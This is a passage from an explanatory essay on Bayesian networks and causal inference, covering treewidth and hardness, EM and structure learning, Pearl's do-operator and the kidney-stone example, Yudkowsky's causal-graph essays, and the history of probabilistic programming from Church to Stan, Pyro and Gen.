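These networks are also unusual because they contain conditions that hold with certainty. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, traced the hardness to conditional probabilities very close to zero. As Huggins explains, they also found a fast randomized method for networks in which no variable's probability changes by too large a factor when its parents change. Holmes's alarm already fits this condition poorly, since its probability ranges from 0.001 to 0.95, a factor of 950.

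### How the connections affect the cost

The time exact inference takes depends much more on how densely the graph is connected than on how many variables it has. The usual measure of this density is treewidth. To find it, one links all the parents of each variable to one another, drops the arrowheads, and groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, in the grouping that makes that cluster as small as possible. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) describes the standard algorithm's running time as exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network.

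A chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables has a treewidth of 1, so the program handles about a thousand tables of four numbers each. A 30-by-30 grid of such variables, each linked to its immediate neighbours, has only 900 variables but a treewidth of 30, so its largest cluster has 31 variables and over two billion combinations of values. Limiting each variable to a few parents, as network designers often do, is not enough to keep clusters small, because even this grid needs at most two parents per variable.

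A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle. Kwisthout and colleagues proved that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth efficiently, assuming that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) showed that even restricting the networks to an especially convenient family of densely connected graphs does not allow inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. These results let the numbers in a network's tables take any values, so an algorithm may still be fast on networks with particular numbers.

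Worst-case hardness thus rules out a method that is fast and reliable on every network. But the networks people want to use need not be among the hard ones, and many are sparse enough for exact inference. Hardness is also no reason to prefer logic or neural networks, because any system that answered all the same questions correctly would face the same difficulty. It does weaken Yudkowsky's hope that one exact theory could replace years of work on special cases. The theory defines the right answer, but engineers still have to find an approximation that suits each densely connected network.

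### Learning the tables

So far, a person has supplied the tables and the arrows. If the records include every variable, a program can learn the tables by counting. To find how often an earthquake alone sets off the alarm, it takes the nights with an earthquake but no burglary and computes the share on which the alarm went off. It can fit each table separately because the logarithm of the factorized probability is a sum with one term for each table.

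Even in this network, the effects of rare combinations are hard to estimate from data. A burglary and an earthquake coincide on one night in 500,000, or about once in 1,400 years, so no record will be long enough to estimate that row of the table. A noisy-OR, which assumes that each cause triggers the alarm independently, can fill the row using the other three. It predicts an alarm 96% of the time, close to the 95% in the table.

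Latent variables are much harder. Suppose that the records show alarms and earthquakes but never burglaries. The probability of each record is now a sum over both possibilities for the burglary, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. The best values in one table therefore depend on the values in others. The usual remedy is a method called expectation-maximization, or EM:

1. Start with a guess for all the tables.
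2. Use inference to find the probability of each hidden value in each record.
3. Count these probabilities as fractions of a case. For example, if the current tables give a 37% chance of burglary on some night, that night counts as 0.37 of a burglary.
4. Compute new tables from the fractional counts and go back to step 2.

Pearl and Russell compare this kind of learning to adjusting the weights in a neural network in *Bayesian Networks*, and note that gradient methods also work. Each round of EM makes the data at least as probable as before, but the process can stop at tables that are better than similar ones without being the best overall. If the first guess treats all values of a latent variable identically, they will stay identical in every later round. Every round also requires inference on every record, so if inference in a network is slow, training is far slower.

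Experts' tables can also be hard to correct. *Complexity of Belief Networks* points out that test cases often reveal errors in a diagnostic network's initial numbers, and proves that no computationally feasible algorithm can adjust those numbers to fit the test cases in every network.

### Learning the graph

Learning which arrows to draw requires a search among possible graphs. There are 25 ways to draw arrows among three variables without forming a cycle, 29,281 among five, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ among ten. A program usually gives each graph a score that rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity, since extra arrows can always make the fit look better.

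If the graph must be a tree, the search is easy. An algorithm by Chow and Liu measures the mutual information between every pair of variables and adds links from the strongest to the weakest, skipping any that would close a loop. For thirty variables it has only 435 pairs to consider. But a tree cannot represent two causes of one alarm, and the search quickly becomes hard when more complex graphs are needed. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) notes that finding the best network is NP-hard for any limit on treewidth above one. Programs therefore use approximate searches, which may find a good graph but cannot show that it is the best. The paper also cites evidence that limiting treewidth does not greatly reduce how well networks describe real data, and may even improve their predictions.

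A good latent variable can make a graph much simpler. If one disease causes ten symptoms that are otherwise independent, the network needs 21 numbers: one for the disease and two for each symptom. Without a variable for the disease, every symptom may depend on all the others, and the network may need as many as 1,023 numbers. But to discover the disease, a program has to propose a variable that appears nowhere in the data, choose how many values it has and what it affects, and then learn its tables. If the program tries 1,000 graphs, with 50 rounds of EM for each and 10,000 records, it must run 500 million inferences.

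Pearl's book devotes one of its ten chapters to learning structure from data, about 34 pages out of more than 500. Its procedure for finding hidden causes reconstructs trees. The book gives a detailed account of how to reason with a network that someone has supplied, but much less guidance on how a machine could discover the right variables itself.

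## What do causal networks add?

A program that learns a graph from records often cannot tell which way an arrow should point. With just two variables, such as burglary and alarm, an arrow in either direction can reproduce any table of how often they occur together. Holmes can work out the chance of a burglary from either graph, so the direction doesn't matter if he only wants to predict from what he observes. But setting off the alarm himself would not make a burglary more likely, and only the graph with an arrow from burglary to alarm implies this. Pearl's *Causality* (2000) is about this difference between observing a variable and changing it.

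### The do-operator

Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y when someone observes that X has the value x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when someone sets X to x. To compute P(y | do(x)) in a causal network, one deletes every arrow into X, fixes X at x, and leaves the other tables unchanged.

For example, rain or a sprinkler can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Someone who sees a wet pavement should think rain more likely. But pouring a bucket of water on the pavement replaces the usual causes of wetness, so the pavement still becomes slippery while the probability of rain stays the same.

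Now suppose that z affects both x and y, and x affects y. The network's formula is P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z). Setting x deletes the middle factor, and adding up over the values of z gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

For mere observation, the rules of probability give

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The formulas differ only in their weights. The first weights each z by its share of the whole population, and the second by its share of the cases where x happened.

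### The kidney stones

A well-known medical comparison shows how much the weights can matter. Charig and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, counted an operation as successful if it had removed the kidney stones or reduced them to less than 2 mm after three months. Treatment A was open surgery. In treatment B, the surgeon reached the kidney through a small puncture. B seems better overall, but *Simpson's paradox* gives the results by stone size:

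| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than Treatment B on both small and large stones, but B did better overall. Wikipedia's article on Simpson's paradox explains that this happened because doctors tended to give A to the severe cases. Large stones made up 75% of A's cases and only 23% of B's.

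Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. Using these weights for both treatments gives

P(success | do(A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 83%

P(success | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 78%

So if doctors gave everyone the same treatment, A would succeed more often, provided that stone size was the only thing that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result. It may not have been the only one. According to *Confounding*, the operations took place in London hospitals between 1972 and 1985. If one method was more common in later years, general improvements in care could also distort the comparison.

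### When the formula holds

Pearl's general condition is the back-door criterion. Adjusting for a set of variables Z gives the right answer if

- no variable in Z is an effect of X, and
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.

Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if the variable is a common cause or a step in a chain. Holding a common effect fixed opens a path, because explaining away then makes its causes depend on each other. Adjusting for every measured variable is therefore a mistake. The data must also include both treatments at every value of Z, or the average over Z cannot be computed.

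To see why the first part matters, suppose the 700 patients in the same table had been in a trial where a coin toss decided who got drug A and who got drug B. The rows now show whether a patient's blood pressure was low or high after treatment, and high pressure makes recovery less likely. A leaves 75% of its patients with high pressure, and B only 23%. Adjusting for blood pressure would hide this advantage of B. The totals now give the right answer: B is better, with 83% of its patients recovering compared with 78% for A. The recommendation is the opposite of the earlier one, even though every number in the table is the same.

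The data cannot show which story is true. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, notes that a graph with a link between every pair of variables has no testable implications, so confidence in the answer must rest entirely on the assumptions behind the graph. When no measured variables meet the back-door criterion, a further set of rules called the do-calculus can sometimes still derive the effect from the graph. Otherwise, the effect cannot be determined from the graph.

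### Counterfactuals and the three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

1. **Association:** how likely is a customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss as well?
2. **Intervention:** what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its price?
3. **Counterfactuals:** what would Joe earn if he had finished college, given that he left after two years and earns what he does?

The third kind of question is about a particular person and something that did not happen. Answering it requires an equation for each variable that includes the unmeasured influences on it. Suppose that salary, in thousands of dollars, is 20 + 5 × years of college + u, where u covers everything else about a person and averages zero. Joe has two years of college and earns 35, so his u is 5. With four years of college and the same u, he would earn 45. That differs from the average salary if an intervention sent everyone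 to college for four years, which would be 40.

Even a perfect experiment can fail to answer counterfactual questions. If half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. A randomised trial gives the same result in both cases. But a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

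### What the rationalists did with causal graphs

Yudkowsky used causal graphs at length in three works. Only *Timeless Causality*, from May 2008, dates from the period of the main essays. His paper on decision theory followed in 2010, and his introduction to causal diagrams appeared on LessWrong in October 2012, the same autumn that a deep neural network won the ImageNet contest.

*Timeless Causality* responds to the physicist Julian Barbour, who holds that time is not a basic feature of the universe. Yudkowsky wanted to keep cause and effect even if Barbour was right. He imagined a long record of two quantities, divided into slices, with nothing to show which end came first. Chance determines the two values in each slice separately, with odds that depend on the slice before. Once an observer knows both values in the earlier slice, learning one value in the next slice doesn't help predict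 the other. But knowing the later slice can make the two values in the earlier one dependent. If a window is broken and Alpha did not throw the rock, Betty probably did, even though the two children decided independently. An observer can therefore compare the slices on either side of a given slice and identify the past as the one that makes the two values between them independent.

The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that the values arise separately. A commenter gave the example of buying two windows of equal mass with money from two bank accounts. Vandals break both windows, and some of the glass falls indoors and some outdoors. The mass of each window can be calculated from the two piles together but not from the bank balances, so by that test the broken glass came first. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that his method would not work if the laws were deterministic in both directions.

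*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) used causal graphs to analyse Newcomb's Problem. A being that predicts people perfectly offers someone a choice between taking an opaque box alone and taking it together with $1,000. The being has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A reasoner who uses P(outcome | action) takes only the opaque box, because people who do so get $1 million. A reasoner who uses P(outcome | do(action)) takes both, because deleting the arrows into the action leaves the contents of the box unchanged, so taking both adds $1,000.

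Yudkowsky wanted a theory in which the agent takes one box, and he thought the usual graph was missing a variable. Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone who has inspected both machines completely but hasn't done the multiplication is still unsure what answer they will show, but knows both will show the same one. No physical cause in the graph accounts for this, so Yudkowsky added a variable for the result of the calculation. He then treated the agent's decision as the result of a calculation that the predictor has also worked out. Setting that result to "one box" changes both the choice and the prediction, so the agent expects $1 million rather than $1,000.

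Yudkowsky used causal graphs to define good decisions, but this does not help a machine learn such a graph. He left open how to assign probabilities to unfinished calculations, and suggested asking a human mathematician for the time being.

*Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, which Yudkowsky posted on 12 October 2012, is closer to machine learning. It asks whether a survey can reveal what causes what, and uses invented data on 422,742 people. In these data, overweight people exercise less, and so do people who use the website Reddit. If exercise affected both weight and Reddit use, those two should be correlated, but about 14% of people use Reddit whether they are overweight or not. Yudkowsky concluded that weight and Reddit use both affect exercise, and that exercise affects neither.

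His second conclusion is safer than his first. The survey would look the same if weight had no effect on exercise and a hidden gene caused both weight gain and a dislike of exercise. Both conclusions depend on the assumptions that no two influences cancel exactly and that there are no feedback loops. A commenter objected that weight and exercise are the sort of variables that form loops, since they influence each other over months.

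Ilya Shpitser, a researcher who had worked with Pearl, made a more basic criticism in the comments. A Bayesian network only describes a distribution and becomes a causal model when one adds claims about interventions. The post never introduces the do-operator, although Yudkowsky had explained it two years earlier in his decision theory paper. A later LessWrong post, *A Bayesian Explanation of Causal Models*, also described the earlier post as a poor introduction to the subject.

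### Pearl's claim about curve fitting

In 2018 Pearl used the three levels to criticize deep learning, in papers and in *The Book of Why*, a popular book written with the science writer Dana Mackenzie. He placed deep learning on the first level, alongside "textbook curve-fitting exercises". He argued that no amount of passively collected data can by itself answer a question about an intervention.

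A simple example proves the core of this claim. Suppose earthquakes occur in 10% of years, recessions in 20%, and both in 8%. If earthquakes cause recessions, then P(recession | do(earthquake)) is 80%. If recessions cause earthquakes, it is 20%. A program that receives only the yearly records gets the same input in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is wrong in at least one of them. More years of data would make the 8% estimate more precise but would not show which event causes the other. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved more generally that, for almost all causal models, answers at one level of the hierarchy do not settle every question at the next.

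Yudkowsky's survey does not contradict this, because he added assumptions to the data. Pearl's argument is about the information a system receives, not the kind of system it is, so a graphical model trained on the same records would have the same limitation. Pearl described seven tasks as beyond "current machine learning systems" in one version of his paper and beyond "associational learning systems" in another (Pearl 2018). The second wording fits the proof better. A neural network that controls a robot can learn from its own interventions, and one trained on the results of experiments has second-level data. Language models are trained on many reports of experiments, so researchers have to test their causal reasoning directly.

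Pearl also saw a use for deep learning. Once a graph has shown that P(y | x, z) is the quantity to estimate, a neural network may be the best way to estimate it, especially if z consists of thousands of measurements.

### Where do the variables come from?

A causal network starts from variables that someone has already named. A kidney scan may contain a million pixels, and none of them is "stone size". Changing a pixel alters the image without affecting the patient. Pearl's theory explains how to reason about stones and treatments, but not how a mind that receives only pixels could learn those concepts. Yudkowsky's complaint about logical AI and Socrates applies here too.

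A poor choice of variables can also make a causal question meaningless. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful and a protective kind. Raising total cholesterol has no single effect, because the result depends on which kind goes up. Pearl himself suggested in *Causality* that the causal direction inferred from statistics may match the direction of time only because of the variables people choose.

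Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, tried to do without a given list of variables. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time* connects his work with *Timeless Causality*. Instead of starting with a few variables, Garrabrant considers every way of dividing up the possible states of the world. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
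| X = 0 | 1% | 9% |
| X = 1 | 81% | 9% |

X and Y are correlated, and a graph of these two alone leaves the direction open. But they are equal 10% of the time whether X is 0 or 1, so a third variable, whether X and Y are equal, is independent of X. Garrabrant infers that X came first and that Y resulted from X and something independent of it. This inference depends on a variable nobody had listed. Each way of dividing up the possible states defines a variable, and the number of ways grows from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten, so nobody could search a million pixels like this.

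Researchers in causal representation learning aim to train neural networks that turn raw data, such as images, into a small number of variables suitable for causal reasoning. Bernhard Schölkopf, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out this programme in *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (2021).

Passive data are not enough for this either. Suppose two independent quantities, the brightness of a lamp (a) and the position of a ball (b), generate a set of pictures, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A model built on these mixtures can generate exactly the same pictures, so separate snapshots cannot show which pair is the natural one. But if someone moves only the ball between two pictures, b changes and a does not, while both mixtures change. A learning algorithm that favors descriptions in which an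 intervention changes few variables will therefore select the lamp and the ball.

In 2023, Chandler Squires and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where all the relations are linear. Data from one intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the variables and the arrows between them, except for the variables' order and scale. The learner does not need to know in advance which variable each intervention affects. If even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can fit the data equally well. This result answers the objection, but it requires someone to intervene on every hidden cause separately. Much of the experimental work has also used simulated data or simple artificial scenes, where the researchers already knew the right variables.

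## What was probabilistic programming meant to do, and how far did it get?

Every network described so far has a fixed list of variables. That is enough for a burglar alarm, but a radar operator doesn't know in advance how many aircraft are in the sky. In probabilistic programming, the modeller writes a program that makes random choices and produces data. A general algorithm then works out which choices probably produced the observed data. Because the same algorithm is supposed to work for every program, a scientist would only have to describe how the data might have come about.

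### Running a program backwards

Suppose an angler catches a fish in a small pond, tags it and puts it back. The next fish she catches is the tagged one. She wants to know how many fish are in the pond, and writes this program:

```
n = 1
while flip(0.5):
    n = n + 1
same_fish = flip(1/n)
```

Here flip(p) gives "yes" with probability p. The first three lines express the angler's prior that the pond has one fish with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. The last line makes the second catch the tagged fish with probability 1/n. The number of tosses varies from run to run and has no upper limit. If the program also gave each fish a weight and a species, the number of variables would be uncertain, which a fixed network cannot represent.

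The simplest inference method is rejection, which keeps only the runs that match the evidence. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 have one fish, and in all of these the second catch is the tagged fish. About 250 runs have two fish, and the tagged fish is caught again in half of them. Including the runs with more fish, about 693 runs match the evidence, so the probability that the pond has only one fish is about 500/693, or 72%.

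Because rejection is wasteful when the evidence is improbable, the usual alternative is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that starts from one run that fits the evidence and alters one random choice at a time. Suppose the current run has one fish, so the loop made a single toss and got "no":

1. The algorithm redraws this toss and gets "yes".
2. The loop therefore continues and needs another toss. If that gives "no", the new run has two fish.
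3. The algorithm compares the two runs. The tagged fish is half as likely to turn up again in a pond with two fish. The new run also has two tosses to choose from, so the algorithm would pick the one that leads back only half as often. Multiplying these gives 1/4, so it accepts the new run with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays with the old one.

For the reverse move, from two fish to one, the same calculation gives 4, so the algorithm always accepts it. Over many steps, runs with one fish again make up 72% of the total. The main difference from sampling in a Bayesian network is that changing one choice can create or remove later ones.

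### Church

Church, the best-known early language of this kind, came from MIT in 2008. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues named it after the logician Alonzo Church and based it on Lisp, a programming language with a long history in AI. Its central command, "query", takes a program and a condition and returns a sample from the runs that meet the condition. The version of query that uses rejection sampling is a Church program a few lines long.

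Their first example was the familiar case of rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. They conceded that a Bayesian network shows the dependencies more clearly, but the Church program is easier to extend. If the modeller does not know how often it rains, she can replace the fixed probability with a random one, and observations from other days then help to estimate it. She can also suppose that days fall into types, for example by kind of cloud, without specifying the types.

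These extensions depend on storing the results of random choices. An ordinary random function gives a new answer each time it is called, so a program that checks Tuesday's weather twice might get rain the first time and sunshine the second. Church's "mem" command stores the first answer and returns it on later calls. A program can then describe infinitely many days, drawing each day's weather only when needed.

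The language's most original feature, the stochastic memoizer, sometimes returns an old answer and sometimes draws a new one. In its standard setting, after k calls it makes a fresh draw with probability 1/(k + 1) and otherwise repeats the value of a randomly chosen earlier call, so common values tend to become more common. After 100 calls, it will have returned about five different values on average. A modeller can use it to sort days, people or words into types without choosing the number of types in advance, and that number can grow as more data arrive.

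Church could also express recursive grammars and planning problems. To plan, the modeller treats success as already observed and infers which actions led to it. In one small game, a player tries to get past position 5, but moving on a red light may send the player back to the start. The program moved on red most often near the start, where going back would lose little progress. A query inside another query could represent one person reasoning about another. Because programs are also data in Lisp, a Church program could generate other programs and infer which of them explains the observations.

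In principle, this gives Jaynes's robot a source of hypotheses, because a prior over programs can cover explanations that nobody has listed. But the robot would still have to find the good ones. Goodman and colleagues admitted that their implementation was too slow for typical machine learning. Their algorithm that alters one choice at a time did not yet work for programs that use "mem", so it could not run many of their most interesting examples.

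### What LessWrong readers made of it

In 2010 a LessWrong reader who knew little Lisp asked others to write about the language Church. The reader thought inferring causes from data was a necessary building block of AI, and noted that Church's creators had already founded a company, Navia Systems, to build computers for this purpose. Church reminded another reader of CES, a robot language that Yudkowsky had praised.

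A commenter who evidently knew the field said that people who build a probabilistic model usually have to write an inference method for it too, and that a language like Church is attractive because it separates the two. Someone replied that this sounded like a terrible idea, because modellers write special methods to keep inference from taking impossibly long, and often accept a worse model just because it allows a fast method.

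The first commenter largely agreed, calling the general methods of the time "very limited" and saying that how to convert complex models into tractable ones was mostly an open problem. The remaining advantages were clarity and convenience, since a modeller could write down a complicated model and immediately get some inference, even if it was inefficient.

The objection follows from the hardness results for Bayesian networks. Every network can be written as a short program, so an algorithm that works for all programs must also handle the hard networks. Someone therefore has to find out what makes the useful programs easier and exploit it.

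### Learning a character from one example

The most impressive result came in 2015, when Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum described a system that learned an unfamiliar handwritten character from a single picture, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Their dataset, Omniglot, contained 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, drawn online by paid workers whose pen movements were recorded.

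The system, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a small program for drawing it. To invent a character, it chooses a number of strokes and assembles each from a library of simple pen movements. It then sets each stroke to begin at the start or end of an earlier one, somewhere along it, or independently. To draw an example of the character, it runs the program with some random variation and converts the pen's path into an image. The system learned the library and all the probabilities from 30 alphabets and was tested on different ones.

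In the main test, the system saw one picture of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. The system inferred several likely drawing programs for one picture and measured how well each could be adjusted to produce the other. The table also includes a later neural network that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum retrained on the same task for *The Omniglot challenge* (2019).

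| | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning | 3.3% | 4.0% and 4.3% |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 13.5% | 22.3% and 24.0% |
| Prototypical network (2019 test) | 13.7% | 29.3% and 30.8% |

The two figures in the last column are for different sets of five alphabets. Forty people who took the test had an error rate of 4.5%, although they answered quickly and were not paid for accuracy.

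The system could also draw characters. Judges saw nine new examples of a character drawn by people and nine drawn by the system, and they identified the system's 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When the system had to invent characters in the style of an unfamiliar alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. They did somewhat better when they watched films of the strokes appearing, with 59% right. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and a version that drew every character as a single stroke had a 14.0% error rate.

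This result is strong evidence that a model with the right structure can learn from very little data. But the model's designers supplied much of that structure, including pens, strokes and the ways strokes join, and the system trained on recordings of pen movements, while the neural networks had only pictures. The result therefore shows less about how a machine could discover such a structure for itself.

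The paper also did not vindicate general-purpose inference. In its supplement, Lake and colleagues report that ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo was slow and poor at switching between different ways of drawing a character, so they wrote a special method. It thins the lines to one pixel, finds where they end or fork, and traces them with random walks that favour smooth turns. This produces up to 150 candidate drawings, and the program refines the best. The sceptic on LessWrong had predicted that modellers would need such tricks.

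Neural networks later caught up on the classification test, at first with more training data. Researchers quadrupled the number of characters by rotating each one by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counting the results as new characters. With this and further distortions of the images, one network got errors down to 1.5%. In their 2019 review, Lake and colleagues objected that most people know only a few alphabets, and that no new system had attempted all five of their tasks, which include drawing and inventing characters. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) then presented a neural network that did better than both people and Bayesian Program Learning without the additional images. It too had some built-in structure, for comparing parts of two pictures, but no built-in knowledge of pen strokes.

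More recent work has moved from isolated characters to documents. In *Classifying the Unknown*, Simon, Mocaer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, Rosetta, to read sequences of unfamiliar symbols. Users give it a few examples along with the text, and it needs no retraining. The test differs from Lake's, so the error rates aren't comparable, but the result shows that a neural network can acquire, from training alone, the ability to learn new scripts.

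### Breaking CAPTCHAs

Vicarious, a California company, applied similar ideas to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots. Its co-founder Dileep George explained in WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017) that earlier attacks had exploited weaknesses in one particular kind of CAPTCHA, so a website could stop them by changing its CAPTCHA slightly. His team wanted a program that could find letters however they overlapped.

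Their model, the Recursive Cortical Network, is a graphical model despite its name. On its website, Vicarious contrasted it with neural networks that assume very little about images. The model treats an object's outline separately from its surface, and the object separately from the background. Inference works by passing messages, as in Pearl's method, and the same process recognises letters and decides where one ends and the next begins. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, the company's 2017 paper in Science, reports that the model, with 300 times less training data, beat deep neural networks on a hard test of reading text in photographs. The model also solved about two thirds of Google's reCAPTCHA puzzles. A CAPTCHA was considered broken if a program could solve even 1% of its puzzles.

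On the Omniglot test, however, the model had an error rate of 7.3%, more than twice that of Lake's system. A model of outlines and surfaces suits printed letters better than pen strokes, so its efficiency depended on how well its assumptions fitted the task.

*Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017), by another group, approaches CAPTCHAs from the opposite direction. It describes a program that generates CAPTCHAs in several styles, and neural networks that learned to read them from its output. The networks were fast and very accurate, but brittle when the real puzzles differed from the generated ones. Improving the generator made them more robust. The paper points out that such a network can also speed up inference in the program that trained it, by proposing likely letters for the program to check. Explicit probability and neural networks can therefore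 be combined, with the modeller still writing down how the data arise and the network learning to guess the causes quickly.

The American Bazaar reports that Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought Vicarious in April 2022 for an undisclosed price, after Vicarious had raised about $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos. George took a smaller group to DeepMind. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, called the split slightly strange and noted that Vicarious had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. In 2026 Intrinsic moved into Google, where it will work with DeepMind and the Gemini models, according to *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI* (Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi, 2026).

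### DARPA's programme

In March 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning. In its announcement, the agency complained that every new application of machine learning took a Herculean effort, even for a team of experts (DARPA, 2013). The programme's manager, Kathleen Fisher, said in a comment reprinted by GPS Daily that she hoped to do for machine learning what high-level languages had done for software 50 years earlier, when they freed programmers from writing instructions for a particular machine.

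DARPA's *Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning* lists five aims: shorter code, faster and cheaper development, more sophisticated models, less need for expertise, and models that combine many subjects and tools. The agency planned 46 months of work. One company, Charles River Analytics, received a contract worth more than $5.7 million.

The best account of what came out of it is Stanford University's *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2019), the final report of a team led by Noah Goodman, the first author of the Church paper. The team built a language called WebPPL, which runs in a web browser, and found several ways to speed up inference:

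- When the algorithm alters one random choice, a simple implementation reruns the whole program. The team's method stores earlier results and recomputes only what has changed, which made each step 20 to 100 times faster on several common models.
- Where the unknowns are continuous, the algorithm can use the slope of the probability to decide how to change them. This made it possible to generate designs for stable stacks of blocks, where small random changes had failed.
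- A neural network can learn from earlier inferences which choices are likely to fit new data. In computer graphics, programs with such a network produced satisfactory results up to ten times faster. The report calls this amortized inference, because the cost of training is spread over many later uses.

These are real advances, but the report also says that inference in probabilistic programs is often intractable, and that many languages rely on sampling methods that don't scale to large datasets. In 2019 it still described AI for non-experts as something the field "holds the promise of" delivering. The team found that a more modest application, flexible data analysis, was among the most useful things people did with these languages.

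Avi Pfeffer of Charles River remained enthusiastic. In *Probabilistic Programming*, a talk to engineers who combine data from several sensors, Pfeffer (2019) said that probabilistic reasoning was difficult for all but the simplest models and that the new languages greatly reduced the effort. But later accounts of AI said little about DARPA's programme. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020), a review of the agency's work, gave neural networks their own section and mentioned probabilistic programming only in a list of programmes.

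### The languages people use

The languages that spread most widely were less general than Church. Stan, which Andrew Gelman, Bob Carpenter and others first released in 2012, uses the slope of the probability to take long steps towards plausible values. This works very well for models with hundreds of continuous unknowns, but Stan cannot sample whole-number unknowns directly. The angler would have to write out a sum over the possible numbers of fish herself, and stop it at some maximum. PyMC offers similar methods in Python.

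Pyro went further towards deep learning. Goodman's group developed it with Uber's AI laboratory after finding JavaScript too slow for large calculations. It runs on PyTorch, a standard tool for training neural networks, and relies mainly on variational inference. Users can put neural networks in the model, the approximation, or both. Stanford University counted Pyro among the programme's main transfers to industry.

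An MIT group that included Mansinghka, one of Church's creators, introduced Gen in 2019. Users can write their own inference strategies and combine them with ready-made ones, while the system handles the error-prone mathematics. This design partly gives up the separation of model and inference that had attracted LessWrong readers to Church, so that people can use knowledge about their problems that isn't built into a general algorithm.

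Statisticians and scientists have found these tools very useful. In 2020, researchers at Imperial College London used Stan to estimate how much lockdowns had slowed COVID-19 in eleven European countries. A team including several of Pyro's developers later used Pyro to analyze 6.4 million genomes and find mutations that helped the virus spread. The explicit model is the main reason to use these tools for such work. Researchers want to know the size of an effect and how uncertain it is, which they couldn't learn from a neural network that only predicted next week's cases, however accurately.

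Support from technology companies was less steady. Facebook built its own language, which *HackPPL* (2019) describes, and in 2020 Cottel, Shah and Arora released a benchmark for comparing such languages, hoping to encourage their use in industry. In November 2022 Facebook, by then called Meta, laid off its probabilistic programming team. Uber closed its AI laboratory in 2020, and several of Pyro's developers moved to the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. Navia Systems, the company that had interested LessWrong readers, changed its name to Prior Knowledge and became part of Salesforce in 2012.

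Commercial use continues where data are scarce and someone has to justify a decision. In January 2025 Google released Meridian, a free program that estimates how much each kind of advertising adds to a company's sales. A firm may have only two or three years of weekly figures, so prior knowledge matters, and Meridian samples from the posterior with the same kind of method as Stan. Its users don't have to write an inference algorithm, which is roughly what DARPA wanted, but they still need to choose sensible priors and check that the sampler has converged. Some researchers now have language models write the probabilistic programs.

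## What could graphical models do by 2012, and what replaced them?

While probabilistic programming was still mostly a research subject, ordinary products already used simpler graphical models. Around 2010, engineers used them to turn speech into text and to translate web pages. Researchers used them to find names in news articles, sort documents by subject and trace the outlines of objects in photographs. Within about ten years, neural networks had replaced graphical models in nearly all of these tasks. In several fields, engineers first replaced one part of a graphical model with a neural network and removed the rest later.

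### Speech

Speech recognition was probably the greatest commercial success of graphical models. A recogniser cuts a recording into short frames, about a hundred per second, and describes the sound of each frame with a few dozen numbers. The standard method was a hidden Markov model, a chain of latent variables, one per frame. Each variable represents the piece of a speech sound that the speaker is producing, and depends only on the variable before it. A Gaussian mixture, or weighted sum of bell curves, describes the range of sounds for each piece. Exact inference is fast on a chain, and EM can learn the model's parameters from transcribed recordings.

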